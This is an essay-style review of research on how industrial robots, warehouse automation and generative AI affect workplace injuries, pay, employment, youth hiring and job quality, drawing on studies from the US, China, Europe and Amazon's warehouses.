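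The opioid epidemic, rather than robots, may explain part of the rise in deaths. It was spreading in the same years and hit some industrial areas especially hard. The result holds after adjustments for Chinese imports and for separate trends in manufacturing areas, but neither adjustment accounts for how many painkillers local doctors prescribed.

### Chinese cities and European industries

VoxDev's *How robots have improved worker safety in China* (2025) summarises a study of deaths as well as accidents by Luo and co-authors, who estimated robot exposure for Chinese cities in much the same way. Between 2013 and 2019, China's stock of industrial robots grew from about 127,000 to 757,000, while serious workplace accidents fell by around 82% and the death rate by 51%. Accidents and deaths fell faster in cities with more exposure, even when the researchers excluded cities with a lot of mining.

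By their estimate, robots account for most of the national improvement. That is a lot to attribute to one technology when safety could have improved for many other reasons. The accident figures also come from city governments' bulletins, and officials may prefer to report fewer accidents. A household survey provides a separate check. In it, a one-standard-deviation increase in robots reduced workers' chance of injury by 2.25 percentage points, with the largest reductions among older and less educated people.

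Luo and co-authors also tried to separate the effect of safer jobs from that of changes in who works. They attribute less than 2% of the effect to people leaving employment, and more of it to improvements within occupations than to workers moving into safer ones. If they are right, changes in who works explain little of the Chinese result.

De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic found smaller effects in Europe. *Do robots save lives and prevent workplace injuries*, Reljic's article on the website of the robot industry's international federation (IFR), reports that growth in robot use from 2011 to 2019 was associated with falls of about 4.3% in the rate of workplace deaths and 3.2% in the rate of injuries. The researchers adjusted for changes in employment and the mix of occupations. They found these falls only in high-tech industries such as electronics and pharmaceuticals, not in the low-tech factories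 where most of the injuries happen.

The benefit also appeared only in countries such as Germany and Austria, where works councils (elected bodies that represent a firm's employees) share in some decisions, and not in countries where the councils had only a right to be consulted. The two groups of countries differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that a robot's effect on safety depends partly on how the firm reorganises the work around it.

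### Robots in Amazon's warehouses

Factory robots often take over a whole task, such as welding, and work at a distance from people. Most of Amazon's robots instead carry shelves to a person who stands at a workstation and takes items off or puts them on. This eliminates the walking and much of the lifting, but the worker still has to reach for and grasp the items.

Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made someone miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries include broken bones and bad falls, while non-severe ones include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, according to *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, an article about the study from Greenwood's university, George Mason.

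The effect of robots on total injuries depends on how common severe and non-severe injuries were to begin with. Suppose a warehouse without robots has 4 severe and 3 non-severe injuries a year per 100 workers.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Without robots | With robots |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Non-severe | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.0 | 7.7 |

Total injuries rise by 10% while severe ones fall. If the warehouse started with 6 severe and 2 non-severe injuries, the total would instead fall from 8 to about 7.1. The total rises whenever the warehouse starts with more than about 52 non-severe injuries for every 100 severe ones.

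The two kinds of injury could move in opposite directions because robots change the work itself. Nicholas Anway, writing on the labour-law site OnLabor, notes that people in warehouses without robots often walk 10 to 20 miles a day on concrete. Robots remove most of that walking, but workers can then handle far more items. Targets rose from around 100 items an hour to 300 or 400. One worker had to shelve an item every 11 seconds, or about 2,900 in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. She bent for the heavy items and climbed a stepladder to reach the upper shelves, and after two months she had bulging discs in her back.

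Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran also found that sprains and strains rose more at robotic warehouses than at others during busy periods such as Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. The robots are there all year, so this supports the idea that the pace of work causes some of the injuries. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. According to George Mason University, those who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" but described much higher targets and monotony that left some burned out.

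Assembly-line workers also stood in one place and worked at a machine's pace. Kowalski's *Unfulfilled* (2025) surveyed more than 1,500 workers at 16 warehouses of another American retailer, where people filled orders with robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Workers with robots reported less say over decisions and less use of their skills than workers with carts, and about as much of both as workers with conveyors. The survey suggests that the robots brought back some of the disadvantages of the assembly line. Braverman would have expected this, although walking less is easier on workers' feet and knees.

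### How severe is severe?

The term "non-severe" makes many injuries at robotic warehouses sound milder than they are. A strained shoulder that keeps a worker from her normal job for weeks counts as non-severe if she never misses a day of work. *Failure to Deliver* reports that in 2024, injured workers at Amazon's American sites spent 1.69 million days on light duty and 210,000 days off work.

Some of the shift from severe to non-severe injuries may also come from a change in company policy. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021) describes Amazon's programme of offering injured employees temporary light duty. As the programme spread between 2018 and 2020, lost-time injuries at Amazon's warehouses fell from 5.5 to 2.6 per 100 workers, and light-duty cases rose from 1.4 to 3.3. The 141-warehouse study includes those years. The programme would have little effect on the study's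 comparison if it reached every warehouse at the same time, but it would exaggerate both the fall in severe injuries and the rise in non-severe ones if robotic warehouses adopted it earlier or had more light work to offer.

Reclassification could not explain the whole pattern. In the worked example, severe injuries fall by 1.6 and non-severe injuries rise by 2.3, so 0.7 new injuries would remain even if every missing severe case had become a light-duty case. Reclassification also would not explain why strains rise more at robotic warehouses in the busiest weeks.

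### The dispute over Amazon's figures

Amazon and the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, disagree about whether the company's robotic warehouses are more dangerous. The Center found that in 2019, among warehouses handling small and medium-sized items, those with robots had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers and those without had 5.1, a gap of about 54%. Amazon says injury rates were lower at its robotic sites in 2022, and GeekWire reports the company's figures.

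| Who made the comparison | Injuries counted | Year | Rate at robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Organizing Center | Days off or light duty | 2019 | 54% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | All recorded | 2020 | 14% higher |
| Amazon | All recorded | 2022 | 15% lower |
| Amazon | Days off | 2022 | 18% lower |

The unions count light-duty cases as "serious" injuries, but Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran would call most of these cases non-severe. Serious injuries by the unions' definition can therefore be higher at robotic sites even though severe injuries by the researchers' definition are lower. Amazon's figure for days off is consistent with the researchers' result.

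The two sides' figures for all recorded injuries do conflict. Amazon may have made its robotic sites safer between 2020 and 2022, and it may also have compared different kinds of warehouse. If its non-robotic group included warehouses for bulky goods, such as furniture, the robotic sites would look safer partly because their workers lift smaller things. The unions avoided that problem by comparing warehouses that handle similar items, but the robotic sites may still be newer or busier, or have less experienced staff.

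If one warehouse installs robots and another does not, tracking injuries at the first over time avoids the fixed differences between the two buildings, but other changes there in those years may also affect its injury record.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse that installs robots | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| Warehouse without robots | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |

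Comparing how injuries changed at the two warehouses, as researchers do with a staggered rollout, suggests that robots added 0.5 injuries per 100 workers. A comparison made only afterwards would show 88% more injuries at the warehouse with robots, and could lead someone to attribute the whole difference to the robots. Tracking the robotic warehouse alone would suggest that robots made it slightly safer.

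The best-known site is Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California. According to an investigation by the newsroom Reveal that Anway cites, serious injuries there became almost four times as common within four years of the robots' arrival. Long-standing differences between Tracy and other places can't explain this rise, but new managers, new products or better record-keeping could explain part of it. Rates also rose across Amazon's American warehouses, but only by about a fifth between 2017 and 2019. Reveal had records from 28 warehouses, so Tracy may also be an extreme case.

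The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. Amazon reports that its worldwide rate of recorded injuries fell by 43% over six years, and its lost-time injury rate by 70%. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, finds an improvement of only about 10% in the United States between 2020 and 2024. Its comparison starts in 2020, when injuries were unusually low because of the pandemic, while Amazon's starts before the pandemic. In the Center's figures, lost-time injuries more than halved, but light-duty cases rose from 3.3 to 4.5 per 100 workers.

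### The robot or the target

The pandemic also gives some evidence on whether the machines or the targets cause the injuries. In March 2020 Amazon stopped disciplining warehouse staff for working too slowly, and in October it brought back revised targets. The injury rate across its American warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020. The gap in injury rates between robotic and other sites seems to have narrowed too, although the unions' figures for the two years cover slightly different injuries. Since the robots were still in use, this suggests that the pace of work was the cause. But the pandemic also changed how many people Amazon employed and how close together they worked.

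According to the unions' summary of the Senate committee's findings, Amazon commissioned its own studies of the fall. The staff who carried them out recommended easing the pressure to work fast, but senior managers rejected most of the recommendations to avoid slowing production. InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026) reports that Amazon disputes the unions' and the committee's conclusions, calling them flawed and out of date.

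The machines have changed since the 141-warehouse study ended in 2020. Amazon now has more than a million robots. Some newer workstations bring items to between mid-thigh and mid-chest height, so workers bend and stretch less. A robot called Vulcan handles the highest and lowest shelves, which workers would otherwise reach with a ladder or in an awkward posture. These changes address a common cause of strains, which Amazon says still make up about 57% of its recorded injuries. Their effect on total injuries will depend partly on whether managers raise the hourly target once each item takes less effort.

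## Pay and employment records

Tax and payroll records can show what happens to a warehouse worker who quits with a bad back, or to one whose job a robot has taken over, after they no longer appear in their employer's injury log. Employers report what they pay each worker, usually every month, and in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands researchers can follow the same person from one employer to another for many years.

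Pay and employment records reliably show what someone earned, how many days or hours the employer paid for, and when the job began and ended. They contain almost nothing on control, strain or learning. If an AI assistant saves a teacher two hours of marking and the school fills those hours with harder work, her pay and recorded hours stay the same. The records also usually omit the reasons for a change. Payroll shows when someone left and how much a bonus fell, but not whether she resigned or lost her job, or whether a software score reduced the bonus.

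### An average that rises without a raise

Suppose an office employs ten juniors on 30,000 a year and ten seniors on 60,000, so average pay is 45,000. If five juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to 50,000, although nobody got a raise. This composition effect can hide a pay cut, as the last row shows.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total pay | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
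| Before | 10 | 10 | 900,000 | 45,000 |
| Five juniors leave | 5 | 10 | 750,000 | 50,000 |
| Five juniors leave and everyone else takes a 5% cut | 5 | 10 | 712,500 | 47,500 |

It is better to follow everyone who worked there before the technology arrived, wherever they go. The averages alone could make it look as if the technology had made these jobs better paid. Following only the fifteen people who stayed would correct that mistake, but it would leave out the five who left, who may have lost the most.

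### Dutch workers whose firms automate

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, used Dutch records that include firms' spending on automation. Firms tend to automate in bursts, spending heavily in one year and little in the years around it. The researchers compared workers at firms having a burst with workers at firms that had theirs some years later. Since both groups worked for firms that automate, the comparison doesn't require those firms to resemble firms that don't.

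*Firm-Level Automation* (2020) found that Dutch firms that automate grow faster than firms that don't, in both revenue and employment. But the automating firms' employment growth slows markedly around the time they automate. A study that simply compared the two kinds of firm would find more jobs at the automating ones and could miss the harm to people who already worked there.

Workers were more likely to leave their firm after it automated. Over five years, they lost an average of 9% of one year's earnings, or 3,600 euros in total for someone earning 40,000 euros a year. Few people probably lost that amount, because the loss came from fewer days worked and so must have fallen mainly on people who spent time without a job. The average would be the same if nine workers in a hundred each lost a full year's pay and the rest lost nothing.

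*Automatic Reaction*, a 2019 version of the study, reports that wage rates hardly changed and that unemployment and other benefits made up only part of the lost income. Automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and did so more gradually. The losses were larger among older and middle-educated workers and at small firms, perhaps partly because small firms have fewer other jobs to offer someone whose tasks have been automated.

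Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers. That fits the distinction between automation and augmentation if firms bought most of those computers for people who kept doing the task. But the researchers classified the spending and not how firms used what they bought, so this is only a plausible reading.

### Robots and newcomers in Germany

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) followed German workers between 1994 and 2014. They found that new service jobs made up for the lost manufacturing jobs, and that robots did not make existing manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Most stayed with their employer, and many moved to a different occupation there. The decline in manufacturing employment came entirely from firms creating fewer jobs for young people entering the labour market.

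The Dutch study covers many kinds of automation in every private industry outside finance, including small firms. German robots were concentrated in manufacturing, where large plants can retrain a welder and move him to another job in the same plant. German employees also have more influence over such decisions than workers in many countries. Either difference could explain why German firms adjusted by hiring less.

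The loss to newcomers is also harder to measure. Researchers can compare a displaced worker's new wage with the old one, but a school-leaver who would have joined a car plant in 1995 and went into a warehouse or an office instead has no earlier wage to compare. They can find his loss only by comparing places or occupations, which makes it easier to confuse with the effects of other changes.

### Automation of jobs that paid above the market rate

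The Dutch result on wage rates is reassuring, but Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024) that automation tends to eliminate the jobs that pay best for a given level of skill. Suppose a packer earns $30 an hour at a plant where a union has won good wages, and could earn $20 doing similar work elsewhere. If a machine that does her job costs $25 an hour, her plant saves $5 an hour by buying it, but a plant that paid $20 would not buy it. The packer moves to the $20 job and loses $10 an hour.

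Economists call the extra $10 a rent, meaning pay above what the worker could get elsewhere. In this example the worker loses $10 an hour and the firm saves $5, so together they are $5 an hour worse off. The machine is a poor substitute for the packer, and it's profitable only because her wage included that rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation explains about half of the growth in wage gaps between groups of American workers from 1980 to 2016. A fifth of that effect came from lost rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Pay within the affected groups became more equal because the members with the best-paid jobs lost their advantage. They also estimate that these lost rents offset most of automation's productivity gain.

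How bad this is for the workers depends on why the job paid more. If the extra $10 compensated the packer for heat and noise, she lost the money but also escaped those conditions, so her new job might be no worse overall. Distinguishing that case from a union premium requires data on working conditions as well as wages. The Dutch wage rates also suggest that the loss of rents isn't universal. In a country where many employers in an industry pay similar rates, a worker who changes firms may have less of a premium to lose.

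### Two years of chatbots in Denmark

For generative AI, the most detailed records on people already in work come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of workers' chatbot use to official monthly records of their earnings and hours up to December 2024. The surveys covered 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching.

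The researchers compared how earnings and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and for those that hadn't. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. On a salary of 60,000, that is 1,200 a year, so they could have missed a smaller change. The result held for intensive users, early adopters, early-career jobs, and workers who said the tools helped them a lot.

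The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had already found minimal economic effects. The 2026 update puts more emphasis on how work changed. Employers reorganised tasks, and workers took on new ones, such as producing content with AI and overseeing its output. People who adopted chatbots were also more likely to switch occupations, but with no net change in pay or hours.

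A worker's job can therefore change a good deal while her pay stays the same. Someone who used to write advertising copy and now checks a chatbot's drafts may have a more interesting job or a duller one, and the Danish records don't show which. The records also end before the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, which can carry out long tasks that earlier chatbots could only help with, so the study is weak evidence about those two years, though it is strong evidence about the first two.

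### Young Americans in exposed jobs

In the United States, the clearest change is in who gets hired. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample covers the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The researchers sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and looked at workers aged 22 to 25. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers each group had at the start, the more exposed group had 89 at the end and the other had 110. The researchers put the gap at 19%, the amount by which 89 falls short of 110. By the same measure, it was 15% in July 2025.

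Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often in both kinds of occupation, and the drop was at least as large in the exposed ones.

The type of AI use also mattered. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand over a task or get help with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but there was no similar fall where users mostly get help. In the second kind of occupation, workers over 40 did slightly better. Higher interest rates are unlikely to explain that pattern, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

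The case for AI as the main cause is weaker than these results suggest, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they haven't measured a causal effect. Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic, and their lead over the least exposed jobs grew by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, then shrank by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, leaving about 17 to explain.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The most exposed jobs employ many graduates, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35%. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed shrank from 18 percentage points to 9. The payroll data can't show which figure is closer to the truth. The smaller one is right if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the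 pandemic, but the larger one is closer if AI hurts graduates because it can do what universities teach.

The gap is also smaller in official surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the American Community Survey, which could be chance. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but they disagree on education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore much stronger for office work than for the whole American economy.

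Base pay has barely responded to AI. Among people who stayed with the same firm, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Looking at stayers and recruits separately avoids most of the composition effect in the office example. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which are largest in the kind of well-paid jobs that AI affects most.

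Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that pay rises where AI removes the simple tasks and falls where it removes the expert ones, so the two effects might cancel out. A simpler explanation for why pay has not changed is that firms find it easier to leave a vacancy unfilled than to cut salaries. If so, pay may change later.

### Hiring in France, Canada and Sweden

France shows a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the French central bank in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs. Yet firms that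 use AI intensively do not employ significantly fewer people in total than other firms.

Those results are compatible because fewer French contracts are ending too. Suppose an office of 100 people loses 20 a year and hires 20 to replace them. If only 15 leave the next year, it needs only 15 recruits, so hiring falls by a quarter while the office stays the same size. Most of the people who miss out will be young, because young people are the ones looking for a first job.

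Part of the fall in hiring could therefore come from employees staying in their jobs because the economy is uncertain, which may have nothing to do with AI. This would explain the wider gap in exposed occupations only if people there had become especially reluctant to leave. American data on separations point slightly in that direction, but the researchers think firms have cut hiring by more than this reluctance would explain.

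A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Another of the agency's studies, by Mehdi and Frenette, lists other possible causes, including the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid demographic shifts and trade tensions with the United States. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment grew in occupations at all levels of exposure to AI, but more slowly for people under 30.

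The Swedish evidence falls somewhere in between. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are losing ground in AI-related fields while employment of older workers in those fields rises. It attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy. Separating the two seems sensible, since a weaker economy can explain why employers advertise fewer jobs overall, but less easily why the remaining jobs go to older people.

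Computer programming offers another way to separate the effects of AI from those of weak demand. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, finds employment falling while output rises in both France and the United States. If customers were simply buying less software, both would fall. Any source of higher productivity could produce this pattern, but in programming AI is the obvious candidate. INSEE expects young entrants to bear much of the adjustment in employment.

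### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things over different periods, and they compare different groups.

| Study | What it compares | Period | Finding on young workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces, by use of chatbots | To December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours in early-career jobs |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | American occupations, by exposure | To June 2026 | Employment 19% behind less exposed jobs |
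| Bergeaud and colleagues | French occupations by exposure, and firms by AI use | Since late 2022 | Larger fall in permanent hiring in exposed jobs |
| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian occupations, by exposure | To December 2025 | Slower growth than for workers aged 30 to 49 |

Timing explains only some of the disagreement between Denmark and the United States. The American gap has widened a good deal since 2024, but it had already reached 13 points in the ADP data by then.

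The choice of comparison probably matters more. The Danish study compares people who use chatbots with people in similar work who don't. If every employer in an occupation hires fewer juniors because managers expect AI to do the work soon, users and non-users are affected alike, and the comparison misses the effect. The American study compares occupations exposed to AI with others, so it would detect that drop in hiring, but it would also pick up anything else that has affected office work, such as remote working. Journal du Net notes that jobs that can be done from home also tend to be easier to automate, so the effects of AI and remote working are hard to separate.

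Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms like the Danish study did, but got a result closer to the ADP one. They used the résumés of 62 million American workers and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. Junior employment then fell sharply at adopting firms relative to others, while senior employment stayed largely the same. A 2026 version extends the data to 65 million workers.

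Juniors lost out in one study but not in the other, possibly because a firm that recruits people to install AI has gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. The recruiting firm may also have been planning to reorganise anyway. Résumé data are less complete than the Danish registers because they miss people who never post a résumé.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. For young people in exposed jobs, I give more weight to the evidence of a decline than to the null results, because the decline appears in payrolls, contracts and résumés. How much of it AI has caused is still uncertain, and the Canadian evidence is a reason not to assume that AI caused all of it.

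### Where displaced workers go next

A fall in employment harms displaced workers less if they can find equally good jobs. A call-centre agent who loses her job after her employer adopts a chatbot might find work processing orders, but for 10% less pay.

Office jobs like this are among the first she would look for, but AI can do many of the same tasks there, so she may have to change jobs again. The lower pay would also suggest that her new employer doesn't fully value what she learned working on the phones.

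But her payroll record would look the same if she had accepted lower pay to leave work she disliked or to live somewhere else. To measure the cost of displacement, researchers would have to compare agents at centres that shrank with similar agents at centres that didn't, as Bessen and colleagues did for automation in general.

### Security for those in post and access for newcomers

Job security describes only the prospects of people who already have jobs. In Germany and the United States, firms mostly kept their existing workers but hired fewer new ones, so job security held steady while jobs became harder to get. A measure of job quality that covers only employees might even improve if the least secure junior jobs disappeared.

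Workers can be insecure even when turnover is low. Suppose a worker has a 10% chance of losing her job in a given year and would need two months to find another. Her expected loss is 0.2 months of work a year. If the chance falls to 7% but the search would take four months, the expected loss rises to 0.28 months. When few firms are hiring, she is also in a weaker position to ask for a raise or turn down extra work, which is what leads to bad jobs in Fahn and colleagues' model. Payroll records can't show whether a worker who stayed felt trapped, so a survey would be needed to find out.

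### Entry-level jobs as training

When entry-level jobs disappear, people lose training as well as pay, because many learn their occupation in these jobs. Firms can afford to teach beginners partly because beginners do simple work while they learn. Suppose a junior employee earns 30,000 a year and produces routine work worth 20,000 and harder work worth 8,000, so training her costs the firm 2,000 a year. If an AI system can do the routine work for 1,000, the firm won't pay her more than that for it. Her work is then worth 9,000 a year to the firm, and training her costs 21,000.

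In principle, the trainee could pay for her own training by accepting a much lower wage, as some apprentices used to. But few people could live on 9,000 a year, and minimum wage laws would often forbid it. The ADP data show no sign of starting pay falling in exposed jobs, so firms seem to be employing fewer trainees instead.

The damage takes years to show. In the earlier example of an office with ten juniors and ten seniors, two seniors might leave each year and be replaced by two juniors who have completed five years' training. If the firm now recruits one junior a year instead of two, it can still fill both senior posts from its existing juniors for about five years. After that, it has one qualified candidate each year for two vacancies. It can hire the other senior from a competitor, unless its competitors have also cut junior recruitment.

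This might not happen, for two reasons. First, AI may reduce the need for seniors as well, in which case a smaller intake would suit a smaller occupation. That would avoid a shortage, though it wouldn't help the people kept out. Second, AI may help beginners learn faster, as it seems to have done for some support agents. If training took half as long, the office could manage with five juniors instead of ten and still promote two a year. But it would still have to hire two a year, and the American and French figures show a fall in hiring itself.

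The ADP study also hints at which skills will be scarce. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and courses, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on practice. The study presents this result as only suggestive. If it holds up, employers increasingly want experience that people can get only on the job, but are offering fewer jobs where they can get it.

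## Surveys of workers who use AI

Researchers can use surveys to ask thousands of people about things that payroll records leave out, such as whether a chatbot has made their work duller, more interesting or more tiring. Surveys about AI have produced conflicting findings, partly because researchers differ in whom they count as affected, whether they interview people more than once, and whether they ask about satisfaction or about features of the job.

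### How the design changes the answer

Suppose AI raises a user's job satisfaction by half a point on a ten-point scale, and a quarter of the people in exposed occupations use it. Researchers who compare exposed occupations with others will find a difference of only an eighth of a point, which could easily look like chance. If they instead compare people who report using AI with people who don't, they can find the full half point, but their result will also reflect any other differences between the two groups that affect satisfaction. Comparing occupations has the advantage of including people who are affected by AI but don't use it, such as a translator who is losing clients to it.

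The share of workers who report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024 the European Working Conditions Survey asked people whether they used AI "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations" at work, with ChatGPT among the examples, and 12% of EU workers said yes. The European Commission (2025) reports 30% from a different survey, which covered more than 70,000 EU workers. Henseke notes that this survey counted anyone who had used "AI-powered tools" for work even once in the previous 12 months, and that its interviews ran into 2025. Counting occasional users raises the share but probably reduces any average effect on users' jobs.

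A one-off survey can only compare AI users with other people. Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can compare each user's answers from before and after she had the tool, so lasting differences between people, such as temperament, don't distort the comparison. But this takes years, so the results often describe older technology.

The choice of question matters just as much. A translator who now gets only the difficult passages might report less monotony, more strain and the same satisfaction as before. Researchers would conclude that AI had improved her job if they asked only about monotony, and that it had changed nothing if they asked only about satisfaction.

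### What European workers reported in 2024

Interviewers for the European Working Conditions Survey spoke face to face with 36,644 workers in 35 countries. Eurofound's *New technologies reshaping work, not destroying jobs* reports that people who use generative AI tend to have fewer monotonous tasks and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they are professionals or managers. Both are signs of a better job, but the survey compares different people at one time, so AI may simply be more common in jobs that were already varied.

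Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports that, in the same survey, 43% of EU workers said technology had created new tasks for them, at least to some extent, and 31% said it had removed some. Almost half (48%) said it had increased their interaction with others, which counts against the common fear that technology isolates people.

These answers are mostly not about generative AI. Even if all its users reported new tasks, they would account for only 12 of the 43 percentage points. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, asked specifically about AI and got similar figures. Among workers who used AI, 30% had lost some tasks and 41% had to do some new ones, while 68% said the main effect was to make them faster.

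Eurofound concludes that technology creates more tasks than it removes, but the percentages only show how many people gained or lost tasks. Someone who lost half her job to a program and gained one weekly report to fill in would appear once in each figure.

Eurofound's *Four decades of data reveal a European workforce transformed beyond recognition* (2026) goes further and treats the figures as a sign that work is intensifying. That doesn't follow either, because a new task may take less time than the one it replaced. The survey's own measure of work intensity only partly supports the claim. Over the past 15 years, intensity has worsened for women but improved for men, even though men are slightly more likely to say that technology has given them new tasks.

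### From exposure to use

Henseke used the same interviews to study who takes up AI and whether it changes their tasks. In 2024, only 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of the workforce used AI, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. A study that treated everyone in the most exposed occupations as affected would have diluted its results, much as in the example above, because about three in four of them did not use AI.

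Education, computer use, industry and type of employer account for part of the link between exposure and use. A rise of one standard deviation in exposure goes with a 10-point rise in the share of workers using AI, or 5 points after adjustment for these factors. Men were about 4 points more likely than women to use AI overall, and 7.5 points more likely in the most exposed occupations. Exposure led to more use in countries where people worked on computers most of the time and where more of them received training. Once Henseke allowed for computer use, a country's output per worker made no difference.

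Compared with similar workers who didn't use AI, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely to say that technology had removed some of their tasks and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been the first to try AI.

To separate the two explanations, Henseke grouped computer users by occupation and country, then predicted each group's AI use from its occupation's exposure and from how common AI was in the country. If AI changes tasks, they should change most in highly exposed occupations in countries where many people use it. Henseke detected no effect of AI use on either kind of change.

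This is stronger evidence about lost tasks than about new ones. The estimate for lost tasks is below zero, and its margin of error includes an increase of only about one point, far less than the 13-point gap between users and others. The estimate for new tasks is 10 points, the same as the simple gap between users and others, but its margin of error is about 32 points either way. AI might therefore have created tasks for many of its users without this method detecting it.

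### Satisfaction, engagement and health

*Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) uses a German survey that followed people from 2000 to 2020, the longest period covered by these studies. It compares workers in occupations exposed to AI with other workers, before and after the technology became widely available. The two groups' well-being had followed similar paths before then. Afterwards, the researchers found no sizeable harm to the exposed group's well-being or mental health, and some improvement in physical health, which they think may come from less physically demanding work.

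When the researchers instead measured exposure by workers' own reports, they found small negative effects. Self-reports identify the people whose work actually involves AI, so the occupational measure may have hidden some harm. But people who are unhappy at work may also notice new technology more readily and blame it. An earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being* (2023), assigned exposure by the first occupation each person had worked in. This keeps people who later left an exposed job in the exposed group, but it also includes people like a former bank clerk who has taught for the past ten years.

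*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the EU, also found a weak negative link with well-being. However, it combined AI with software that allocates work and tracks employees, so it can't show whether people were reacting to AI or to that software.

The Finnish evidence is more recent and measures AI use directly. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) analyses a 2023 survey of 5,742 employees, of whom 9% worked with AI themselves and another 19% had colleagues who did. The survey measured satisfaction with a single question, and engagement by asking whether people were enthusiastic about their work, felt happy when absorbed in it and felt vigorous on the job. The table gives the differences in points, on scales where one standard deviation is about 0.85.

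| Group | Satisfaction, unadjusted | Satisfaction, adjusted | Engagement, unadjusted | Engagement, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with AI, compared with workplaces without AI | +0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.22 | +0.10 |
| Only colleagues work with AI, compared with workplaces without AI | +0.10 | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.12 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| AI is essential to own work, compared with people who don't use AI | +0.18 (marginal) | +0.14 (marginal) | +0.40 | +0.31 |

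The adjusted figures account for occupation, education, health, remote work and other characteristics. Bryson and colleagues conclude that AI has no systematic link with satisfaction but is linked to higher engagement. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because the adjusted effect on satisfaction for people who work with AI could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to +0.14, a range that includes the figure for engagement. The large result in the last row is based on only 99 people.

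AI users were also more worried about their jobs. About 16% of them thought technology might soon replace their contribution, compared with 5% of employees in workplaces without AI. Among all Finnish employees, the share was about 8% in both 2018 and 2023. People who had this fear in 2018 were generally no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their job by 2023, but most of that period was before chatbots were widely used.

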